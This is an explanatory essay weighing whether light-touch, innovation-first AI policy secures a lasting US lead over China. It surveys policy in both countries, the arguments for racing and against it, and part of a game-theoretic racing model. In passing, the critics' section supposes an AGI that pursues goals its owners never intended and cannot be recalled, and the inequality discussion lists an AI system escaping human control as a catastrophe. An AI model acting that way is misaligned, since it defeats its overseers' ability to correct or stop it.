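# Whether innovation-first policy gives a lasting lead in the US-China AI competition

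## The competition and the policies in dispute

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments have made leadership in AI a national goal. Many policymakers in Washington believe the way to stay ahead is to let American companies develop AI as fast as they can and to settle most of the rules later. Their opponents doubt that this approach produces much of an advantage, that the advantage lasts long, or that it justifies the dangers of gaining it.

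### Frontier models and why governments want them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract, work through a mathematical proof and, given the right tools, carry out a long task on a computer with little help. Developers train a model by using software to adjust a very large number of numerical values, called parameters, until the model predicts text and other data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Training and using a model both require compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres that use a great deal of electricity.

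The best-known American developers are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), ByteDance and Tencent. Several Chinese companies have released their strongest work as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The leading American developers mostly keep their best models closed and sell access to them.

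The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out most plainly why the American government treats AI as a contest between states. Its introduction, signed by three of President Trump's senior advisers, describes a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race. The advisers argue that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military advantages. They expect AI to bring new materials, new drugs and an industrial revolution. The plan also calls for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively so that the United States keeps its military pre-eminence. Chinese leaders had reached a similar view by July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. That plan called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and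 tied it to both economic growth and national security.

### What innovation-first policy consists of

Innovation-first policy puts faster AI development ahead of precautionary rules, through light regulation, public support and quick permits. The Action Plan contains all three. On regulation, the White House told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, to re-examine investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the consumer-protection and competition regulator) had opened under President Biden, and to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before giving it AI-related money. Public support includes federal land for data centres and their power stations, and a programme to strengthen the electricity grid.

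The permit proposals in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in full in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, would create new exclusions from environmental review for data-centre work that normally has no significant effect on the environment. They would also extend FAST-41, a federal fast track for large infrastructure projects, to all eligible data centres and the energy projects that serve them. The proposals reflected a worry about China. The White House wrote that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid.

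Permits affect how soon a data centre can open, while safety-testing rules affect what a developer must do before releasing a model. A government can speed up permits and keep its safety rules, as the United States did for a few days in January 2025. Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure on 14 January, while his 2023 order on AI safety was still in force. Trump revoked the safety order within a week but left the infrastructure order standing until July, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online edition of federal law. Evidence that American developers need electricity sooner therefore does not show that they need relief from safety rules, although advocates often present the two as one programme.

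The White House's light regulation still includes some oversight. In the Action Plan, the White House asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks in partnership with their developers. The plan is stricter on biology. It would require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen both orders and customers, and the White House wanted this enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

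Export controls are a separate kind of policy that legally limits sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They work by slowing China and do nothing to speed up the United States. They are also binding rules on American companies, so they don't fit the view that American strength comes from deregulation. The Action Plan calls for tighter enforcement of these controls, yet in December 2025 the same administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A government can thus deregulate at home while either tightening or loosening chip controls. If Chinese developers fall further behind because they lack chips, light regulation of American models is not the cause.

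### American policy since 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies training models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a very high threshold, to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which declares a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, and asked for an action plan within 180 days. The Action Plan followed in July.

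By then the states had become the main source of AI rules, and the administration and its allies in Congress have tried to curb them, with little success. An early attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws inside a budget bill, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The same article cites an industry association's count that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

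Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and he cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute and reports that EPIC disputes that a president or an agency can pre-empt state law at all.

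The pressure has had mixed results. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on consumer notices before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against the 2024 act. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the industry had asked for a veto.

The leading bill in Congress has moved in the states' favour. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. The original version would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline in which the federal law sets minimum requirements and states can keep stricter ones. Lau and colleagues, citing *Politico*, report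 that she also wants disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January 2027, so her version matters more than it would have a year earlier. Also in November, governors of both parties asked Congress to preserve state authority over AI. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes their proposal, under which Washington would oversee risks of national and international scope and the states would govern how people use AI in fields they already supervise.

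The administration's own position also shifted during 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most capable models for government review before release. The review is voluntary and has a 30-day window, which The Next Web contrasts with an earlier draft that proposed mandatory testing over 90 days. Biden's reporting duties were compulsory, so PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) overstates the reversal when it calls the result a full circle back to Biden. Still, the order sets up a federal safety review after Trump had spent the previous year removing one.

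On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The term "super intelligence" comes from the president, who on the same day ordered the government to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an "era of super intelligence". In October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force began work with a 120-day deadline and told the laboratories to report incidents.

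The latest step came on 3 December, when officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. By the January date, each company also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet and review its compliance. The wording is soft and nobody has announced a penalty, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving the accord legal force. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. In early December, a Utah Republican, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate agreed that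 AI needs more oversight but disagreed about who should provide it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Chinese policy since 2017

In its 2017 plan, the State Council called for China to match the world's advanced level in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and safety-assessment methods by 2025. Chinese planners therefore treated regulation as part of becoming a leader, and they began writing rules, first on recommendation algorithms and then on synthetic media, before chatbots became a mass product.

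Chinese regulators had to decide more quickly on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published strict draft rules. Providers would have had to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could honestly do, and to retrain a model within three months after it produced forbidden content. That July, the regulator and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which dropped the three-month deadline and replaced the guarantee with a duty to take effective steps to improve data quality. The measures also exempted organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

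The main political controls remained. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that the state prohibits, such as calls to subvert state power. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment successfully and file the algorithm with the regulator. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

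China also has a large programme to promote AI alongside its rules. In August 2025 the State Council published its AI Plus plan, which directs ministries and local governments to promote the use of AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare and administration. The plan sets numerical targets for adoption (the use of AI across firms, public services and armed forces). It emphasises using AI throughout the economy more than owning the single best model.

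China and the United States regulate different things at different points in a model's life, so counting rules does not show which country regulates more lightly. China therefore fits neither of the roles that American debate tends to give it. Anyone launching a public chatbot in Shanghai faces filings and content checks that no federal law imposes in San Francisco. But a Chinese laboratory that trains a powerful model for its own research falls largely outside the 2023 measures, and the state is keen to see AI built and used. Much of China's regulation is also aimed at unwelcome speech, and a model that passes those checks may still be able to help with a cyberattack.

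### Three claims to keep apart

The case for innovation-first policy as a way to win rests on three claims:

1. The policy creates a lead.
2. The lead lasts.
3. The lead is worth its risks.

A lead here means the time between one country reaching a level of AI capability and the other reaching it. The claim that the policy creates a lead means that the United States would be less far ahead under stricter rules, and being ahead is not enough to show this. Executive Order 14179 opens with the statement that the country has "long been at the forefront" of AI, and Trump signed it three days after revoking Biden's rules, so at least part of the lead is older than the policy.

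Whether the lead lasts depends on how quickly AI capabilities spread from the leader to rivals, and on whether the leader keeps advancing at least as fast as the follower. The administration's expectations on this point are hard to reconcile. At the front of the Action Plan, Trump promises to maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the security chapter, his advisers write that the risks in American frontier models probably preview what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future". Both can be true only if the United States produces new advantages as fast as it loses old ones, or if its dominance comes from something other than the models, such as chips or adoption.

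Whether a lead is worth pursuing depends on how the economic and military gains from being ahead compare with any systemic risk the race adds. Systemic risk is the risk of harm that spreads across whole societies or countries and that no single developer or state can contain. The gains may be small if a country builds the best models but uses them poorly. Even a lead of a few months might be very valuable if it comes at a decisive moment. But if gaining a lead made a catastrophe much more likely, it might not be worth it even if the lead lasted several years.

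## The case for putting capability first

Advocates of innovation-first policy usually begin with the consequences of losing. After holding a May 2025 hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, told Fox News Digital that the winner "will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily" (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). Advocates argue that China will not wait for the United States, that American rules slow only American companies, and that an early advantage tends to grow, so lost time is hard to win back. They conclude that the government should let companies build first and deal with problems as they appear.

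The case for putting capability first depends mostly on the idea that an early advantage grows. If the advantage did not grow, spending a few months on safety testing would do the country little harm.

### Why rules should wait

Vice President JD Vance made the best-known statement of the position at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit* reports his warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He wanted power plants and chip factories instead. But he also said that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", though governments must now concentrate on the opportunity, according to extracts printed in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025). His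 argument is that capability should come first because the opportunity may pass.

Cruz cited a historical precedent at his hearing (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He argued that the United States came to dominate the digital economy after Congress deregulated telecommunications in the 1990s and barred new state taxes on the internet for ten years. He said that Europe chose heavier rules, and that the American economy, almost the same size as Europe's in 1993, is now more than 50% larger. He added that European firms receive only 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, a tenth of what American firms get.

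A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, cites nineteenth-century China as a precedent. China resisted railways and factories for fear of social upheaval, and within decades it faced richer, better-armed rivals.

The companies made the same case when the White House asked for advice on its Action Plan. OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". According to McKay's *OpenAI Pushes for 'Freedom to Innovate' in U.S. AI Action Plan*, the company asked for federal law that overrides state AI rules, looser copyright limits on training data, investment in infrastructure, and export controls. Google's submission that month also asked for federal pre-emption and copyright exceptions, and complained that policymakers had focused too much on AI's risks while ignoring the harm bad regulation does. The copyright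 request follows the same reasoning, that a rule meant to protect authors puts American developers at a disadvantage if their Chinese competitors can train on everything and they cannot.

The witnesses at Cruz's hearing were open to some kinds of rules. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that shared technical standards had made the internet grow faster, and she asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI. Three of the four witnesses said yes. The fourth, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, said that standards could help but that the industry did not need them. He also said it would be "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before release. The dispute is therefore mostly about requirements that can delay a release.

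Waiting is right only if such requirements would slow American developers significantly and Chinese developers would face nothing comparable. The European comparison is weak evidence for this, because Cruz himself attributed America's faster growth to both technology and shale oil and gas, and light internet regulation does not explain the growth from shale. The argument also depends on Congress being able to regulate later, once the dangers are clear and the companies are larger.

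### How an early lead could grow

Advocates describe four ways being ahead now makes a country stronger later. These ways involve different parts of the industry, and some could work even if others don't.

**Revenue buys compute.** The company with the best model can charge more for it and attract more customers. It spends that income, along with money from investors who expect the income to grow, on chips. With more chips, it can run more experiments, train a larger model and serve more users. The improved model then brings in more revenue. Dan Wang, a writer on China's economy, writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) that American laboratories earn far more than Chinese ones and also use the money to hire researchers from around the world. Many come from China, drawn by higher pay and access to more compute.

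Rising costs strengthen the effect, because a follower with little revenue may be unable to afford the computing power for its next model. Michael Intrator, who runs the data-centre company CoreWeave, told Cruz's committee that the computing power needed for advanced models had grown about 100,000-fold since 2018.

The cycle breaks if customers won't pay extra for the best model when a slightly weaker one is cheap or free, or if followers can copy results without paying for the research. Wang writes that Chinese engineers have stayed close partly through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies must also turn the money into working data centres. By Wang's figures, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020 and the United States roughly 200. This is why the companies ask for electricity as well as freedom from rules. OpenAI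 (2025) called electricity a "strategic asset" in a second submission to the White House that October. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, but he has changed his mind, mainly because the gap in compute is widening.

**Early users find it hard to switch.** An AI "stack" is the set of products needed to use AI: chips, cloud services, models and the applications built on them. A ministry or bank that adopts one country's stack writes software for it, trains staff to use it, connects its own data and completes security checks. Changing supplier means doing much of this again. Each early sale therefore makes later sales more likely, and feedback from users helps the supplier improve.

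Supporters of this approach conclude that the United States should get its products into other countries before China does. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that the number one factor in the race is "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, warned that countries that struggle to buy American chips will take whatever is available. In the Action Plan, the White House likewise called a failure to meet foreign demand an "unforced error" and proposed to export complete packages of hardware, models and applications, so that today's lead becomes "an enduring global alliance".

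*America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, applies this to Biden's last export rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited what many allies could buy. R Street argues that the rule pushed those allies towards local suppliers and cheap Chinese open-weight models, and so weakened the American position it was meant to protect. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, from American Global Strategies, a consultancy co-founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, adds that the United States has to compete on quantity and price as well as performance.

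Lock-in holds if customers stay when a cheaper product of similar quality appears, and its strength depends on the part of the stack. Moving a large body of software from one maker's chips to another's can take months of engineering. Switching models can be as simple as sending requests to a different provider, although a customer that has tuned its systems closely to one model will have more work to do. A customer can also download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on American chips. Lock-in could thus preserve America's position in chips while doing little for its position in models.

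Lock-in also conflicts with export controls. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser when the Action Plan came out, has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Someone who expects the lead to come from superior compute would want to deny China those chips.

**The first country to get a weapon can use it before its rival has a defence.** Suppose a new model can find serious flaws that people have missed in widely used software. The country that has the model first can repair its own systems and, if it chooses, break into its rival's. The advantage lasts until the rival gets a similar model or fixes the flaws some other way. American Global Strategies similarly claims that a battlefield commander who combines satellite and sensor data faster than the enemy can act before the enemy understands what is happening.

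The military value of a lead depends on how long it lasts compared with the time armed forces take to field a new system. A six-month lead is worth little to an army that takes two years to field software. American Global Strategies describes the advantages from nuclear weapons, precision-guided munitions and cyberspace as "temporary windows". It thinks AI is different because it can be used in everything from logistics to intelligence analysis. That breadth could make the gains larger, but it also means that many more organisations have to change how they work before a country gets those gains.

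**The leader sets standards and norms.** Technical standards, such as those for how programs exchange data or how a laboratory tests a model, often begin as one company's product. Smith told Cantwell that the national standards institute adopts standards but does not necessarily create them. If most of the world already uses American products, official bodies are likely to approve American methods, and competitors then have to adapt. The White House also wants to compete directly for influence in these bodies. Its Action Plan complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

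Norms concern what AI systems should do and for whom. Cruz argues that AI will carry the values of whichever country wins the race, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and treated American leadership as a safety policy in itself. He wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" is letting any other nation set the global standard, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

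This case assumes that influence over standards follows market share and that a model keeps its values after users adopt it, and neither is certain. The European Union changed how companies around the world handle personal data without leading in the technology. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so its developer's values may not last long once people modify it.

### The claim of a decisive advantage

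A rival could in time wear down any of these advantages. Some people make a stronger claim, that the first state to reach very advanced AI will gain a lead that no other state can ever close. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set it out in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of 2024. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the work of a human expert at a computer, including an AI researcher.
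2. A laboratory can then run a vast number of copies of this system day and night, and compress years of research into months.
3. The systems that come out of this are far more capable than people, and their owner can put them to work on weapons, cyberattack and industrial production.
4. The owner gains such military and economic superiority that a rival even a year or two behind can't defend itself.

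Aschenbrenner compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army while taking few losses. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power, and Transformer quotes his warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

The claim would make a short lead much more valuable. Under the four mechanisms above, a lead of several months brings several months of extra sales and somewhat better weapons. If Aschenbrenner is right, the same lead could settle the contest for good, provided the country holds it when AI begins to automate research. For that to happen, research would have to speed up greatly even though experiments still take time and compute. The gap would also have to widen before the follower automated its own research. The leader would have to keep its methods secret and be willing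 to use its superiority against a nuclear-armed state while it still could.

People can believe in a decisive advantage without favoring light regulation. Aschenbrenner himself thought that American laboratories were too easy to steal from, and he expected the government to take charge of the most advanced work. Transformer reports that similar ideas influenced Biden officials, who responded by restricting China's access to chips. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in which a group of democracies would build AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for adopting democracy.

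Trump's advisers have been more sceptical. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks said that winning means the world runs on the American stack. So the officials who did most to remove American rules have mostly argued from market share, which is a more modest case and one in which speed matters less.

### Why advocates accept the risks of haste

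Many advocates admit that moving fast is dangerous but think losing would be worse. A commentator in WORLD's *An America First agenda for AI?* compares the situation to the early nuclear age, when it seemed better for America to have a dangerous product than to let an authoritarian rival get it first. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Cruz expects that China would use AI for global surveillance and control if it won. Vance told the Paris summit that countries that partner with authoritarian suppliers chain themselves to a master who will seize their information infrastructure.

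The argument is stronger when the alternative is for the United States to slow down alone. Chinese developers could still build the same systems, so the world would still face most of the danger, and the United States would give up its lead for little added safety. A fair comparison therefore counts only the risk that American haste adds.

It can be written as an inequality. Speed is worth its risks if

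*(cut in the chance of losing) × (harm from losing) > (rise in the chance of catastrophe) × (harm from catastrophe).*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving fast lowers the chance of losing to China from 30% to 20% but raises the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 8%. Speed is then worth it if losing would be at least three-tenths as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who fears permanent authoritarian rule over much of the world could readily accept that, though someone who thinks the catastrophe might kill everyone probably would not.

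People who agree on how bad Chinese dominance would be can still disagree about whether the inequality holds. If American speed hardly changes who wins, the left side is close to zero whatever the harm from losing. If Chinese developers speed up in response to American ones, the right side grows. Some catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control, would be as bad for the United States if an American company caused them as if a Chinese one did.

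### The Chinese counterpart

Chinese leaders make a similar argument about dependence. At a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, in October 2018, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and told officials that China must hold a leading position in its core parts. At another session in April 2025, he called on the country to master advanced chips and basic software and to build an AI system under its own control. This is the American lock-in argument from the buyer's side. If relying on foreign technology exposes a country to pressure from its suppliers, American chip controls give China a reason to become self-sufficient as fast as it can. Xi's 2025 remarks, like the State Council's 2017 plan, also called for new laws and for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies.

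Angela Zhang, a scholar of Chinese law at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that China's AI regulation is much softer than it looks. She contends that the rules give the public little protection and that the state uses them mainly to signal to companies, investors and local officials that it wants the industry to grow. She concludes that this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but may also let regulators fall behind the technology until accidents happen.

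American Global Strategies likewise describes Chinese industry as "very lightly regulated" despite heavy state intervention. But Wang's account of the laboratories suggests that a company can face few safety rules and still have much to fear from the state. The laboratories' leaders remember how Beijing turned on the entrepreneur Jack Ma in 2020, and the government now presses them to buy domestic chips that are worse than the American ones they want.

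If Zhang is right, American safety rules have no real equivalent in China, which supports Cruz on one point. Her argument gives less support for a lasting lead, because the advantage she describes is short-term and carries a risk of accidents that could end it.

### Who profits from the argument

AI companies benefit greatly when Washington accepts that it is in a race. Transformer traces how they have used the idea. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that the claim was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, warned about China while winning large Pentagon contracts. OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every request. A political fund backed by OpenAI's Greg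 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that would, in its words, help China gain "global AI superiority". Soon after his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

When the Action Plan came out, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise for it from businesses. The chip designer Arm welcomed faster data-centre construction and the promotion of American exports, both of which would help it sell more designs.

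None of this shows that the argument is wrong. A company can profit from a true claim, and who makes the argument doesn't affect whether revenue turns into compute or customers get locked in. Companies with a commercial interest also reach different conclusions. Nvidia opposes chip controls, arguing that America wins by selling its technology everywhere, while Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese laboratories, supports tighter controls. Both say their policy is the way to beat China, and they cannot both be right. Critics have backers as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks.

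A company's self-interest matters most where the public has to take its word. Outsiders can count data centres and compare models, but they can't easily check Altman's claim that vetting before release would be disastrous. Two years before he made that claim, he had called for AI regulation at the Senate.

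## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Critics of innovation-first policy argue that a country that drops its safety rules to get ahead ends up less secure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Gilad Abiri, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, takes the rivalry as given and asks whether deregulation brings the national security its supporters promise. He leaves aside whether the two countries should cooperate instead.

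### Abiri's three premises

Abiri calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could add by reducing risk. He argues that they can be right only if three things are all true:

1. The lead a country gains by deregulating lasts.
2. Safety rules delay developers enough to matter in the race.
3. Arriving first brings more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment costs.

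Chinese developers caught up quickly with far fewer resources, and Abiri takes this as evidence that leads don't last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity, and nearly twelve times its private investment in 2024. He attributes the catch-up to falling costs, open research, theft, and researchers taking their knowledge to new employers. A country that deregulates therefore accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

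These figures show how close two scores were, but not whether the leader will stay in front. Suppose Chinese developers match every American model nine months after it appears. Each American advantage would last only nine months, but the United States would stay nine months ahead as long as its developers kept improving their models. To show that the lead is fleeting, Abiri would need evidence that the delay is shrinking towards zero. His figures also stop in early 2025, and researchers have since measured the gap again.

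He also concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as breakthroughs in defence. Aschenbrenner expects a short lead to bring such benefits, so showing him that AI spreads quickly would not change his mind. He would have to be persuaded that rushing to win is too dangerous.

**Delay.** Abiri denies that American companies are racing an unregulated rival. He reports that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. He also argues that good rules can speed up an industry. Firms that tested new products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator reached the market 40% sooner than firms using the standard process. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in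 the most recent period. He credits fixed deadlines, clear standards of evidence and proper funding. Against Cruz's comparison with Europe, he cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mainly on weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, and restrictive immigration and labour rules.

The finance and drug examples compare quick regulation with slow regulation, but advocates want to know how quick regulation compares with none. A wait of 9.9 months before each release would use up most of a lead that Abiri himself measures in months. His evidence on China is also mixed. Besides the six-month delay at Baidu, he reports that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. Both can be true, since regulators get faster with practice, but the Baidu delay suggests that safety rules do slow companies down, and the quick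 approvals suggest that Chinese companies no longer have much of a handicap. He is more convincing when he says that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one. He admits that bad design is expensive, and puts the cost to American banks of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, at over $50 billion a year.

**Security.** Abiri groups the dangers of haste into three time horizons, taken from Dario Amodei's Senate testimony in July 2023. Over the first year or so, he worries about disinformation and cyberattacks. The usual remedies for disinformation are labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to show, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. AI companies promised labels but mostly failed to deliver them, so he thinks a law is needed to require them. Over one to three years, he worries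 that models will give small groups the expertise to make biological weapons. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and require tests of dangerous models before release, but a company racing to release has little reason to look hard for problems. Beyond three years, he considers AGI. If it pursued goals its owners never intended, they might be unable to recall it, and the country that built it first would have gained nothing.

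Abiri also thinks that rushing by the leader helps whoever is behind. Advocates of racing say democracies must build AGI first so that it carries their values. Abiri replies that a rival could take the finished model and remove those values. His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He says the parameters of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but Meta published that model for anyone to download. A closed, well-secured model could be much harder to get.

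Several of these dangers have little to do with how fast companies develop frontier models. A government can require labels on synthetic video while letting developers train whatever they like, and the Action Plan itself would tighten DNA screening. American law also can't stop someone from downloading a Chinese open-weight model and misusing it. The harms Abiri describes are therefore good reasons for certain rules, but only some are reasons to slow development.

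### How talk of a race can start one

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a trap in which each country drops its rules because it expects the other to, and both end up more exposed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, examines the source of that expectation in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that people who describe AI as a race help to create one.

Racing could create what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. In one possible case, an American executive tells officials that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The officials loosen rules, restrict chip sales and announce that the United States will dominate. Chinese leaders may until then have cared mostly about using AI in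 factories and public services. Now they see a rival trying to get permanently ahead of them, so they spend more on advanced models and domestic chips. The executive can then cite that spending as proof that he was right.

Advocates of racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that American racing makes China more likely to race. If they are right, the United States can't work out what racing is worth by assuming China will act the same way whether or not America races.

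American scientists hurried to build the first atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one before them, but Germany never came near a working bomb. During the project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some of them stayed worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recall that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

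Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument fits Altman's doubtful 2017 story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", but it doesn't explain why the State Council decided that same year that China should lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese leaders wanted a strong AI industry without any prompting from Washington. American talk may have changed their view of the contest, from one over industrial strength to one over permanent superiority. This is hard to check because, as Abiri notes, Beijing makes policy in private and outsiders have to infer its motives from speeches and revised rules. Softer language alone would not end the competition now, because the chip controls and data centres would remain.

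### A model of two teams racing

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects safety. Each team in the model has a certain ability at building AI and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone.

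Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Now take two teams that both know the gap in ability between them, *d*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the follower overtake. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to it. If the follower holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two options are equally good for the follower when

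*s* − *d* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *d*/*e*.

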